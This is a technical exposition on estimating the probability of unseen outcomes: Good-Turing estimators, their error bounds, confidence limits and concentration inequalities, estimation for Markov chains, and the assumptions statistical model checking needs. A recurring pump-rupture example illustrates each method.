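| Ruptures in 1,000 steps | Probability | Good-Turing estimate | True missing mass |
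|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

The estimate and the missing mass both average about 0.009% over all these tests, but they almost never agree in any one test. The estimate is too low while the rupture is unseen. After a single rupture it is too high, because the rupture no longer counts toward the missing mass.

The errors for separate faults largely cancel within a single log when there are 120 rare faults, but the errors for one isolated fault cancel only across many logs, and the engineer has only one log. A log without singletons is good evidence that there is no large collection of outcomes with probabilities around one in a thousand, but it provides very little evidence about whether there is a single outcome with a probability of one in ten thousand.

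The number of singletons also depends on what the engineer counts as an outcome. If the second pump's controller recorded every fault as "fault", there would be no singletons and the estimate would be 0. That estimate would be reasonable, since the log already contains "fault", but less useful, because it would not include the probability of a new kind of fault. If the controller instead recorded the flow rate to ten decimal places, nearly every reading would be a singleton and the estimate would be close to 100%.

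Maurer extends the estimator to measurements of this second kind. The analyst chooses a distance $r$ and counts a reading as a surprise only if it is more than $r$ away from every other reading. The bias is still between 0 and $1/n$, and the typical error is at most $\sqrt{7/n}$, or 8.4 percentage points for 1,000 readings.

An engineer who cares only about dangerous new codes can count only the dangerous singletons. If 2 of the 12 singleton codes stopped the flow of water, the estimated probability that the next code will be new and stop the flow is 0.2%. The leave-one-out argument still holds as long as the engineer defines "dangerous" in advance. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) shows that the error for this restricted missing mass shrinks at the same rate as the error for the total missing mass.

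### How large the error can be

Statisticians usually judge an estimator by its mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. Its square root is a typical size for the error. Rajaraman and his co-authors showed that for the Good-Turing estimator, up to terms that become negligible in large samples, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{E[\hat M(1-\hat M)]+2E[\Phi_2]/n}{n},$$

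where $\Phi_2$ is the number of outcomes that appear exactly twice.

An engineer can roughly estimate the error by putting the observed counts into this formula. With 12 singletons and three codes that occurred twice, the typical error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the estimate of 1.2% is informative. For the first pump, both counts are 0, so the formula gives an error of 0, but the true typical error is 0.03 percentage points, three times the rupture probability. The textbook interval fails in the same way, because it also shrinks to a point when the count is zero.

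The formula also limits the error for every distribution. A fraction times one minus itself is at most 0.25, and the expected value of $2\Phi_2/n$ is at most about $1/e$, or 0.368. Adding these gives Rajaraman and colleagues' upper limit of $0.6179/n$ on the worst-case mean squared error. They also found a distribution that nearly reaches this limit. It has about 1.17 times as many equally likely outcomes as there are draws, and its mean squared error is $0.6080/n$. For 1,000 draws, the typical error in the worst case is about 2.5 percentage points.

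Any estimator of the missing mass has a worst-case error of at least $0.25/n$. The proof uses distributions in which one common outcome has a probability of at least 1/2 and a vast number of others share the remaining probability. Nearly all of that remaining probability stays unseen, so estimating the missing mass is at least as hard as estimating how often a biased coin comes up heads.

Acharya, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass*, closed most of the gap. They showed that Good-Turing's worst-case mean squared error is exactly $0.608/n$ and raised the lower bound for all estimators to $0.570/n$. No estimator can therefore reduce the worst-case root-mean-square error by more than about 3%. They suspect that some improvement is possible, because they found an estimator that achieves $0.570/n$ when all outcomes are equally likely, which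 is Good-Turing's worst case.

Their published paper only sketched the argument for 0.608. Skorski's *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) gave a full proof and showed how the worst case changes when the number of possible outcomes is limited. With at most 100 outcomes and 1,000 draws, his formula gives a constant of about 0.083 instead of 0.608, which reduces the typical error from 2.5 to 0.9 percentage points.

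These results are about absolute error, which can be misleading when the missing mass is small. For the first pump, an estimator that always returns 0 has a typical error of 0.0095 percentage points, less than a third of Good-Turing's. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, use this kind of trivial estimator to argue for measuring error as a fraction of the missing mass.

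They prove that no estimator meets that standard for all distributions. For any estimator, any tolerance below 100% and any sample size of at least two, there are distributions for which the relative error exceeds the tolerance with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Suppose one pump ruptures with a probability of one in a million per step and another with a probability of one in a billion. Each gets through at least 99.9% of 1,000-step tests without rupturing, and nothing else in their logs distinguishes them. An estimator must return the same number for the same log, and no number is within 50% of both probabilities. If we add more pumps, each far less likely to rupture than the last, the estimate can still be that close for only one of them. Favaro and Naulet find that Good-Turing performs optimally under strong assumptions about how the probabilities of rarer outcomes fall off, but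 an engineer can't check those assumptions from a few log entries that contain no rare outcomes.

### Estimators with lower error

The worst case leaves little room for improvement, but an estimator may still do better on the distributions that come up in practice. Lee and Böhme began with the bias. It equals $\sum_x p_x^2(1-p_x)^{n-1}$, and outcomes that appear twice provide an estimate of this sum in the same way that singletons provide an estimate of the missing mass. Subtracting that estimate leaves a smaller bias, which outcomes that appear three times can correct, and so on. The result is an alternating series:

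$$\frac{\Phi_1}{n}-\frac{\Phi_2}{\binom n2}+\frac{\Phi_3}{\binom n3}-\dots$$

The Good-Turing estimator is the first term of this series. The absolute bias of the whole series is $\sum_x p_x^{n+1}$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. So the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on the expected numbers of outcomes seen once, twice and so on.

The correction makes little difference in practice. For the second pump, where three codes occurred twice, the second term lowers the estimate of 1.2% by only 0.0006 percentage points. The typical error is 0.4 percentage points, almost entirely from chance variation in the number of singletons. In their experiments, Lee and Böhme also found about the same mean squared error for the corrected estimator as for Good-Turing.

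Lee and Böhme then looked for estimators with less variation. The expected missing mass can be written in many equivalent ways, each of which suggests a different estimator. They searched these estimators for the one with the lowest estimated error on the given sample, using a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the best. The search took about seven minutes on average. They tested the method on six types of distribution with 200 outcomes each.

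| Draws | Average error relative to Good-Turing | Runs in which the new estimator did better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 88% |
| 200 | 77% | 96% |
| 400 | 84% | 96% |

The errors here are mean squared errors, so a figure of 80% of Good-Turing's means that the typical error is only about 11% smaller. The one failure was on 100 draws from a Zipf distribution, where the average error was 103% of Good-Turing's. In a Zipf distribution, a few outcomes are very common and most are rare. A working machine's log resembles this distribution more than the others, because most of the log records normal operation.

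Lee and Böhme measure error against the expected missing mass, which is an average over all possible samples, but an engineer needs the missing mass of the log in hand. For 200 draws from 200 equally likely outcomes, they report a mean squared error of 0.00117 for Good-Turing, whereas the formula of Rajaraman and his co-authors, which uses the actual missing mass, gives about 0.0030. The difference arises partly because a sample with unusually many singletons tends to have a lower missing mass than average, as the first pump's log does when it contains one rupture. An improvement measured against the expected missing mass may be smaller when measured against the actual missing mass.

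The search can't help with the first pump in any case. To score its candidates, the algorithm has to estimate the unseen part of the distribution. It uses Good-Turing to estimate the total probability of that part, and a formula by the statistician Anne Chao to estimate the number of unseen outcomes. Chao's formula is approximately $\Phi_1^2/(2\Phi_2)$, where $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are the numbers of outcomes seen once and twice. If a log has no such outcomes, the Good-Turing estimate is 0 and Chao's formula gives 0/0.

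### When the number of outcomes is known

An engineer who knows how many outcomes are possible can limit the expected missing mass before running any test. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, proved that with $k$ possible outcomes and $n$ draws,

$$E[M_n]\le\begin{cases}e^{-n/k} & \text{if } n\le k,\\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{en} & \text{if } n>k.\end{cases}$$

The second line follows from the formula for the expected missing mass. Each outcome contributes $p(1-p)^n$, which is small when $p$ is large, because the sample almost certainly contains the outcome, and also when $p$ is tiny, because the outcome has little probability. The contribution is largest at $p=1/(n+1)$, where it is just under $1/(en)$, so the total over $k$ outcomes is less than $k/(en)$. When there are no more draws than outcomes, the worst case is a uniform distribution, which leads to the first line.

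| Possible outcomes | Limit on the expected missing mass after 1,000 draws |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The last row is the example from the beginning, in which the rule of three would have given 0.3%.

For the pump with its four outcomes, the limit is 0.15%, about 16 times the true expected value of 0.009%. The limit is this high because it must also hold for four-outcome pumps with a larger expected missing mass. Berend and Kontorovich show that when there are clearly more draws than outcomes, the worst distribution has one common outcome and $k-1$ rare ones, each with a probability slightly above $1/(n+1)$. This describes a machine that nearly always works but has several faults, each occurring about once in $n$ steps on average, so a test of that length may miss some of them. With three such faults, the expected missing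 mass after 1,000 steps is 0.11%, so the limit could not be much lower.

The limit applies to an average over all logs of that length, and the missing mass of a particular log can be higher. Unlike the Good-Turing estimate, the limit is never 0, but it depends on the engineer having the right value for $k$. An engineer who has not thought of the rupture would count three outcomes instead of four, obtain a limit of 0.11%, and, because all three have occurred in the log, conclude that nothing is missing.

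If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the expected missing mass still tends to 0 as the sample grows, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. Berend and Kontorovich proved that for any sequence of numbers below 1 that decreases to 0, some distribution has an expected missing mass above that sequence at every sample size.

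## Confidence bounds on the unseen probability, and their limits

The Good-Turing estimate for the first pump is 0, although the pump can rupture. For a safety argument, the engineer needs an upper limit that the missing mass exceeds with probability at most δ, whatever the true distribution. Some published intervals don't provide such a limit. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) includes an interval that shrinks to 0 when the log has no singletons. When the estimate is above 0 but small compared with its estimated spread, the upper limit of the same interval is 100%.

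### Adding a margin to the Good-Turing estimate

McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, proved a bound that holds for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$M_n \le \frac{\Phi_1}{n} + (2\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first pump has no singletons, so its bound consists only of the margin, which is 29% for 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05. This is almost 100 times the 0.30% bound that the engineer could claim for a rupture named in advance. Because the margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, bringing it down to 0.30% would take about 9.5 million steps.

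Both the estimate and the missing mass vary from log to log. Since the estimate is not too low on average, to prove the bound it is enough to show that the estimate rarely falls far below its average and that the missing mass rarely rises far above its own.

Bounding the estimate's deviation from its average is the easy half of the argument. Changing one of the $n$ draws changes the number of singletons by at most two, and therefore the estimate by at most $2/n$. McDiarmid's inequality limits the fluctuations of any quantity that no single draw can change much. Here it implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is no more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ below its average.

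The same inequality fails for the missing mass. If normal flow had occurred only once in the log, changing that one draw would raise the missing mass by 0.9. Most of the research has gone into this half of the problem. The best general result so far puts the missing mass at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ above its average. Giving each half an error probability of δ/2 and adding the two margins yields

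$$M_n \le \frac{\Phi_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

which is 14.7% for the pump.

### Why standard inequalities fail

The missing mass is a sum in which outcome $x$ contributes $p_x$ if the sample misses it and 0 otherwise. These terms are not independent, because a draw that produces one outcome can't produce another. McAllester and Ortiz handled this in 2003 with the theory of negative association. If the sample misses one outcome, it has more draws left for the others, so it is less likely to miss them too. The terms therefore tend to offset each other, and the usual kind of exponential upper bound, derived as if the terms were independent, still holds.

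The harder problem is that the terms differ greatly in size. Hoeffding's inequality for a sum depends on the squares of the terms' largest possible values. For the pump, these squares add up to about 0.82, nearly all of it from normal flow. The resulting margin is 111 percentage points, however long the log is. Bernstein's inequality takes into account that normal flow is almost never missing, but it also adds a margin proportional to the largest term, which is 90 points here.

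A useful inequality has to give little weight to a large term that is almost always 0. In *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012), Berend and Kontorovich used one by Kearns and Saul. Let $B$ be 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. Then for every number $t$,

$$E\left[e^{t(B-q)}\right] \le \exp\left(\frac{1-2q}{4\ln((1-q)/q)}\,t^2\right).$$

Hoeffding's inequality has 1/8 in place of the fraction. The Kearns-Saul fraction is never more than $1/(4\ln(1/q))$, which becomes small as $q$ approaches 0.

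The sample misses outcome $x$ with probability $q = (1-p_x)^n$, so $\ln(1/q)$ is at least $np_x$. The term for $x$ has size $p_x$, which puts $p_x^2t^2$ in place of $t^2$. Its contribution to the exponent is therefore at most

$$\frac{p_x^2t^2}{4np_x} = \frac{p_xt^2}{4n}.$$

The square of $p_x$ has turned into $p_x$ itself, and the $p_x$ add up to 1, so the whole exponent is at most $t^2/(4n)$ for any distribution. The standard last step, choosing the best $t$, gives

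$$\Pr\left(M_n > E[M_n]+\varepsilon\right) \le e^{-n\varepsilon^2}.$$

McAllester and Ortiz had already established this bound with a longer proof. For 1,000 draws and δ = 0.05, it limits how far the missing mass rises above its average to 5.5 percentage points. Berend and Kontorovich improved the bound on how far the missing mass falls below its average, raising the constant in the exponent from 1.36 to 1.92, but this side matters less for safety.

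### What later work improved

A bound that depends only on $n$ and δ can't be much tighter than this. Skorski (2021), in *On Missing Mass Variance*, found that the variance of the missing mass is at most about $0.477/n$, which it reaches for a uniform distribution over about $0.44n$ outcomes. For 1,000 draws, the standard deviation in that case is 2.2 percentage points. If the missing mass is roughly normally distributed there, its 95% limit is about 3.6 points above its mean, compared with 5.5 points for the general bound.

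A stronger claim in the literature, with a tail of the form $e^{-cn\varepsilon}$ instead of $e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$, has been ruled out. If such a bound held on both sides of the average for every distribution, the variance of the missing mass would be at most of order $1/n^2$, but it can be as large as $0.477/n$. Skorski (2020), in *Revisiting Concentration of Missing Mass*, traced the claim to a probable mistake in a lemma about negative dependence.

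Any further progress has to use information about the distribution. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, replaced the fixed margin with one that depends on $D$, the expected number of outcomes that appear at least twice. (They calculate $D$ for a Poisson sample size with mean $n$.) With probability at least 1 − δ,

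$$M_n \le E[M_n] + \frac{2\sqrt{D\ln(1/\delta)}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For the pump, $D$ is about 3 and the margin is 0.9 percentage points instead of 5.5. However, $D$ counts common outcomes as well as rare ones. The three outcomes counted in the pump's $D$ are practically certain to appear in 1,000 steps, so they should add nothing to the uncertainty about what is missing. Ben-Hamou and colleagues proved that their margin has the right order when rarer outcomes are always much more numerous than common ones, as with words in a language.

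Skorski's 2020 paper simplified the proof and tightened the result. He reports a fivefold improvement in a test with 10 draws from four outcomes. The gain is much larger in the earlier example of 1,000 draws from a million equally likely outcomes, where Ben-Hamou and colleagues' bound allows for a typical fluctuation of 0.1 percentage points and Skorski's allows for about 0.003.

Skorski's claim that his figure matches the true variance in this example up to a constant factor is wrong. Ben-Hamou and colleagues had shown that when $n$ draws come from $n^2$ equally likely outcomes, the number of different outcomes in the sample has a variance of at most 1. Each outcome here has a probability of one in a million, so the standard deviation of the missing mass is at most 0.0001 percentage points. The discrepancy arises because the proof replaces the real terms with independent ones, which don't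 offset each other as the real terms do. Skorski notes in his 2021 paper that this replacement can make the result much looser.

Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, removed the contribution of common outcomes. His theorem uses the quantity

$$s^\circ_m(P) = \sum_x \min\left(e^{1-mp_x},\, mp_x\right),$$

which is roughly the number of outcomes with a probability near $1/m$. More common outcomes add almost nothing, because the exponential falls quickly, and much rarer ones add little each. The theorem also covers the underestimated mass $U_n$, the total probability of all outcomes whose relative frequency is at most a quarter of their true probability. Missing outcomes are included in $U_n$ because their frequency is 0. For any $n \ge 2$, any distribution $P$ on a finite number of outcomes (at least two) and any δ below $1/e$, with probability at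 least 1 − 8δ,

$$M_n \le U_n \le \frac{336\, s^\circ_{n/112}(P)+2500\,e\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Mourtada gives an example in which the older margin is too large by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Half of the $d$ outcomes have similar probabilities, and each of the others is half as likely as the one before. A long enough sample contains all the outcomes with similar probabilities, but they still inflate $D$.

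The term with $\ln(1/\delta)$ shrinks like $1/n$, and Mourtada shows that it usually can't shrink faster. If some group of outcomes has a total probability of $\varepsilon$, the sample misses the whole group with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, just as it would miss a single event of probability $\varepsilon$. The exceptions are distributions with a large gap between their probabilities, where no group has a total close to $\varepsilon$.

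The theorem describes how the missing mass behaves as $n$ grows, but its constants make it useless for numerical work on the pump. With 8δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 35, although a probability can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only after about 34,500 steps and reaches 0.30% after about 11.5 million, later than McAllester and Schapire's bound does.

### A bound from the number of distinct outcomes

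The first pump's log contains only three distinct outcomes, which is evidence that unseen outcomes have little total probability. The bound derived below uses the number of distinct outcomes, $K$, and the engineer can compute it from the log alone.

Choose $K$ positions in the log without looking at it, for example steps 5, 17 and 400. The outcomes at these steps form a set, and the other $n-K$ steps are independent of that set. If the outcomes outside the set have a total probability above $\varepsilon$, the probability that none of the other steps produces one of them is less than

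$$(1-\varepsilon)^{n-K} \le e^{-\varepsilon(n-K)}.$$

The engineer doesn't know in advance which positions will turn out to contain all the outcomes in the log, so the argument has to cover every choice. There are $\binom nK$ of them, and the union bound multiplies the error probability by that number. Since $K$ is also unknown in advance, each possible value gets the share $\delta/(K(K+1))$ of the error probability. These shares add up to at most δ. Setting $\binom nK e^{-\varepsilon(n-K)}$ equal to the share for $K$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

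$$M_n \le \frac{1}{n-K}\ln\frac{\binom nK K(K+1)}{\delta}.$$

For the pump, with $K = 3$, $n = 1{,}000$ and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.4%. This is about eight times the rule-of-three bound for a named event, because it covers unseen outcomes without requiring them to be named. The formula needs a reasonable number of samples. For a state-action pair with three observed outcomes in ten visits, it gives a bound above 100%.

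The union bound is looser than it needs to be because it counts the same log many times. One of the 900 normal steps, one of the 80 low-flow steps and one of the 20 restarts are enough to represent all the outcomes in the log, so 900 × 80 × 20 = 1,440,000 choices of positions lead to the same set of outcomes. Giving each choice a weight of 1/1,440,000 makes the log count only once. This divides the number inside the logarithm by 1,440,000 and lowers the bound to 1.0%. In general, the divisor is the product of the counts of all observed outcomes.

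The bound is a special case of the sample compression bounds from learning theory. In the 1990s, Floyd and Warmuth proved bounds of this form for prediction rules that can be reconstructed from a few of the training examples. Here the rule is "the next outcome will be one of those already seen". It can be reconstructed from one example of each observed outcome, it makes no mistakes on the log, and its error rate on future steps is the missing mass. Campi and Garatti proved related results for decisions that depend on only a few of many randomly sampled constraints, and their work is part of the theory behind the scenario-based interval of Badings and colleagues.

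Roos, Grünwald and colleagues derived a missing-mass bound that is stronger than the Good-Turing bounds when the sample is small, which makes it another alternative for short logs. They derived it to study how often a classifier errs on cases that were not in its training data.

Maurer counts surprises in the order in which they occur. At each step, the probability of an outcome not seen before is the missing mass of the log up to then, which can only fall as the log grows. If the final missing mass were large, every earlier step would have had at least as large a chance of producing something new, and the log would contain many different outcomes. His result implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

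$$M_n \le \frac{2K}{n}+\frac{4(e-2)\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

or 1.5% for the pump.

### Holding back part of the log

The engineer can do better still by deciding in advance to split the log in half. The last 500 steps are then independent trials of a single event, "an outcome not seen in the first 500 steps", which the engineer has defined without looking at them. If the event never occurs in these trials, the zero-count bound applies, and the event's probability is at most 0.60% with 95% confidence. The same bound holds for the missing mass of the whole log, because every outcome seen in the first half is also in the whole log.

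If the second half contains new outcomes, the engineer uses the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for the number of steps that produced them. New outcomes are very unlikely for the first pump. The rarest outcome in its log, the sensor restart, has a probability of 0.02, so the chance that the 500 steps in the first half contain no restart is about 0.004%.

The table compares the methods for both pumps, on the assumption that the second pump's log contains 30 different codes, 12 of them singletons, and that eight of the last 500 steps produced codes absent from the first 500.

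| 95% upper limit on the missing mass | First pump | Second pump |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester and Schapire | 29% | 30% |
| Good-Turing with the later constants | 15% | 16% |
| Number of distinct outcomes, union bound | 2.4% | 15% |
| Maurer | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Second half of the log held back | 0.60% | 2.9% |

Each limit is valid only for an engineer who chooses the method beforehand or divides δ among all five.

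Splitting the log does best in both columns, but the result depends on the order of the steps, and the second half adds no outcomes to the set. Still, there is little room to improve the bound for the first pump. If the rupture probability were just under 0.30%, more than 5% of all tests would contain no rupture, and in each of them the missing mass would be just under 0.30%. A method that always gave a smaller bound than this for a log without ruptures would be wrong in more than 5% of tests.

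*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) bounds the largest single unseen probability instead of the total, for surveys in which each sample records which of many categories are present. It uses the data to improve on worst-case bounds like Painsky's. For the first pump, the bound from the split log is already tighter than Painsky's 0.78%, because no single unseen outcome can be more probable than the total, which is at most 0.60%.

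### Why relative accuracy is impossible

All of these margins are in percentage points. For rare failures, the engineer might prefer an estimate within 30% of the true missing mass. Favaro and Naulet's result shows that no estimator can guarantee this for every distribution at a given sample size. The estimate might still become accurate for each particular machine once its log is long enough.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), by Mossel and Ohannessian, proves that no estimator of the unseen probability has a relative error that converges to zero on every fixed distribution as the sample grows. Specifically, there are a number $\varepsilon > 0$ and an endless sequence of growing sample sizes such that, for every estimator, there is a single distribution on which the relative error exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $\varepsilon$ at every sample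 size in the sequence. Their proof gives $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and sample sizes of $6.5\cdot2^k$, though they did not seriously try to improve these numbers. The construction starts from a geometric distribution, in which each outcome is half as likely as the one before, and varies it at every scale.

Suppose a machine has an endless list of possible faults, and fault $k$ has a probability of either $1000^{-k}$ or twice that. In a test of 30,000 steps, fault 1 occurs at least 30 times on average. Fault 2, with a probability of one or two in a million, occurs at most 0.06 times on average. About 94% or more of such tests therefore contain fault 1 but no later fault. The missing mass is then almost exactly the probability of fault 2.

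The log looks the same whether that probability is one or two in a million, and no number is within 30% of both. So for at least one of the two values, the estimator is off by more than 30% in about 47% of tests. We give fault 2 that value. In tests 1,000 times as long, fault 2 is common and fault 3 is the one likely to be missing from the log, so we choose the worse value for fault 3 in the same way. Repeating this for each later fault gives one fixed machine on which the estimator is off by more than 30% nearly half the time at every one of these test lengths. Later choices hardly affect the earlier tests, because the later faults almost never occur in them.

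The absolute error still goes to 0 because the missing mass does. The upper limits in the table also remain valid, but no such limit can stay within a constant factor of the truth for every machine. The faults in this example are so far apart in probability that the common ones provide no information about the next rarer one. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that Good-Turing does become accurate in relative terms if we assume that the number of the machine's outcomes grows fast enough as their probability falls.

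### Unseen states in one long run

The bounds so far require independent draws. The successors of one state-action pair are independent, but the states in a single run aren't, because each depends on the one before. The bounds therefore don't directly apply when an engineer has one long recording of a large system and wants to know what share of future time the system will spend in states missing from the recording.

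*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) studies this question for Markov chains that settle into a stationary distribution $\pi$, where $\pi_x$ is the long-run share of time spent in state $x$. The stationary missing mass is the sum of $\pi_x$ over all states the run did not visit.

The Good-Turing estimate can be badly wrong for a Markov chain. Consider a "sticky" chain that stays where it is with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise jumps to one of a million states at random. In 1,000 steps it visits about 100 states, so the stationary missing mass is about 99.99%. But the chain stays in each state for about ten steps on average, and a state appears only once only if the chain jumps into it and leaves at the next step. About 1% of the steps are in such states, and the Good-Turing estimate, which equals this fraction, is therefore about 1%. A longer run doesn't help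 if the number of states grows with it.

The estimate can also be too high. A machine that cycles through 1,001 states in a fixed order produces 1,000 singletons in 1,000 steps. The estimate is then 100%, but the machine spends only 0.1% of its time in the state not yet seen.

The leave-one-out argument behind Good-Turing explains the failure. It compares each draw with all the others as if they were independent, but in a sticky chain the neighbouring steps are mostly copies. Pananjady and colleagues leave out a whole window of neighbours instead. For a window size $\tau$, they check whether the state at step $i$ also appears at any step at least $\tau$ away, and take the proportion of steps for which it doesn't:

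$$\hat M_\tau = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{X_i \ne X_j \text{ for every } j \text{ with } |j-i|\ge\tau\}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, this is the Good-Turing estimator. With $\tau = 50$, almost every stay in the sticky example fits inside the window and counts as unseen elsewhere, so the estimate rises to about 99%. The first of two passes through the data records where each state occurs, and the second checks, at each position, whether the current state's first and last occurrences are both less than $\tau$ steps away.

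The right window depends on the mixing time $T_{\text{mix}}$, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is close to $\pi$ from any starting state. ("Close" means that no event's probability differs by more than 1/4.) Pananjady and colleagues prove that with a window of about $T_{\text{mix}}\ln(n/T_{\text{mix}})$ steps, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{T_{\text{mix}}}{n}\ln\frac{n}{T_{\text{mix}}}.$$

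A run of $n$ steps is thus about as informative as $n/T_{\text{mix}}$ independent draws. Chandra and colleagues had already shown that no estimator can have a worst-case error below a constant times $T_{\text{mix}}/n$, so only the logarithm could still be removed. Since the constants are unspecified, the engineer can't get a numerical confidence limit from the result.

The mixing time is also usually unknown. Pananjady and colleagues suggest choosing the window by splitting the run into thirds. They estimate the first third's unseen probability directly, as the proportion of steps in the last third whose states don't appear in the first. The middle third keeps the two apart. They then try windows of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and take the smallest for which the windowed estimate on the first third is close enough to the direct estimate. They haven't proved that the procedure works, but they tested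 it in simulations.

With independent draws from a uniform distribution, a window of 1 was best and larger windows were only slightly worse. For a chain that jumped with probability 0.5 at each step, Good-Turing's error did not fall as the run grew. A window of 4 was still too small, but with a window of 8 the error began to fall. The best window grew from 4 to 16 to 64 as the probability of staying put rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. The automatically chosen window came close to the best one, except that the chain with a 0.9 probability of staying put needed much longer runs.

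They also tested the estimator on Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, which has 136,092 words after cleaning, 10,542 of them distinct. They treated the word frequencies of the whole novel as the true probabilities and estimated the missing mass of shorter passages. The missing mass fell from about 45% for 600 words to about 10% for 19,200. The estimates were accurate even though prose is not a Markov chain. However, all the window sizes, including Good-Turing's, did about equally well, so the experiment shows that the window does no harm on such data but gives little evidence that it helps.

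For the pump, the mixing time is the main obstacle. If a rupture is permanent, the stationary distribution puts all its probability on the ruptured state, and the chain takes about 13,900 steps to come within 1/4 of it. The 1,000-step log is much too short for any estimator to have a useful worst-case guarantee. If the engineer replaces each ruptured pump, the chain mixes almost at once and spends about 0.01% of its time in the ruptured state. But a log without a rupture then contains only the state "running", so the windowed estimate is 0 for every window the tuning procedure would try.

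## What has to be assumed about the possible outcomes

Every upper limit in the last two sections is above 0, so none of them rules out a positive rupture probability $p$. If $p$ is positive, however small, the pump ruptures with probability 1 over an infinite horizon. An engineer who wants to certify that it never ruptures therefore has to show that $p$ is exactly 0. They can't show this from a log alone, so they also need an assumption about which outcomes are possible, or about how small the probability of a possible outcome can be.

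### Why finite data cannot settle an infinite horizon

Kueffner and colleagues use a coin to explain the problem. Someone tosses it again and again, and we want the probability that heads ever comes up. That probability is 1 if the coin can land heads at all and 0 if it can't. Any finite series of tails is possible in both cases.

The same reasoning limits what any method can achieve for the pump. Take one pump that can't rupture and another that is identical except for a tiny rupture probability $p$. Suppose that some method, given $n$ steps from the safe pump, reports with probability $q$ that the pump's chance of ever rupturing is below 1. The other pump gets through $n$ steps without a rupture with probability $(1-p)^n$, and its log then looks just like one from the safe pump. The method therefore makes the same report about it, falsely, with probability at least

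$$q(1-p)^n,$$

which approaches $q$ as $p$ approaches 0. If the method's error probability is at most δ for every pump, $q$ can't exceed δ. With δ = 0.05, the method can clear a perfectly safe pump in at most 5% of tests, and longer tests don't help. In the other direction, a single rupture proves that $p$ is positive.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves a related theorem for linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing properties of runs, such as "the pump never ruptures". An algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy in every environment from a reasonable number of samples if the property is finite-horizon, but not otherwise, even if it can sample any state-action pair at will.

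Some infinite-horizon questions still have useful answers, because these results concern guarantees that must hold for every system. Suppose the operator retires the pump with a known probability of 0.01 at each step. The probability that it ruptures before it is retired is $p/(p+0.01)$, which the zero-count bound of 0.299% limits to 23%, compared with a true value of 1%. If the data instead suggest that the system can stay in an end component forever, as they do for "running", a single overlooked exit changes the answer from 0 to 1.

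### Assumptions from strongest to weakest

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) quotes Daca and colleagues' observation that "some information about the Markov chain is necessary for providing statistical guarantees". Published methods differ in the information they require. In the known-graph setting, which verification papers call a grey box, the analyst knows the successors of every state-action pair but not their probabilities. In the unknown-graph setting, or black box, the analyst knows neither, but does know a minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$, which is a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

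| Assumption | What the pump's engineer would know | What 1,000 steps without a rupture then establish over an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of successors | The possible outcomes are normal flow, low flow, sensor restart and rupture | The pump will rupture, which follows from the list alone |
| Number of successors | There are four | One outcome is still missing, and its effect is unknown |
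| Minimum probability | No possible outcome has a probability below 0.0001 | Nothing yet, because the log is too short |
| Mixing time | About 13,900 steps | The pump must be able to leave "running" |
| None | Only the log | Nothing, however long the log becomes |

Some methods need the whole graph at the start. Others use an oracle that returns the successors of a given pair, which provides the same information once the analyst has explored every state. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) requires only the number of successors of each pair. An analyst who has seen that many different successors knows that the list is complete. This happens eventually with probability 1, but the graph is incomplete until then. In the pump example, the engineer would wait 10,000 steps on average to see the fourth outcome,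 and would not know beforehand that it destroys the pump.

The mixing time is awkward to assume because it can reveal the probability being estimated. If the pump couldn't rupture, "running" would be its only state and the mixing time would be 0. A mixing time of 13,900 steps implies a rupture probability of $p \approx 0.0001$, since $(1-p)^{13{,}900} = 1/4$. Kueffner and colleagues object that the mixing time is as hard to compute as the reachability probability. The analyst could instead use an upper limit that holds for every model of a given size, but such limits grow exponentially with the size and require an enormous number of samples.

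The order in the table is only approximate. Kueffner and colleagues consider the known-graph setting slightly stronger than the unknown-graph setting because it requires information about every state instead of one number for the whole system. But a minimum probability can't be derived from a list of successors, or vice versa. Some methods use both. Ashok and colleagues include $p_{\min}$ in their definition of a grey box, and Suilen and colleagues need the graph and a positive lower bound for each transition.

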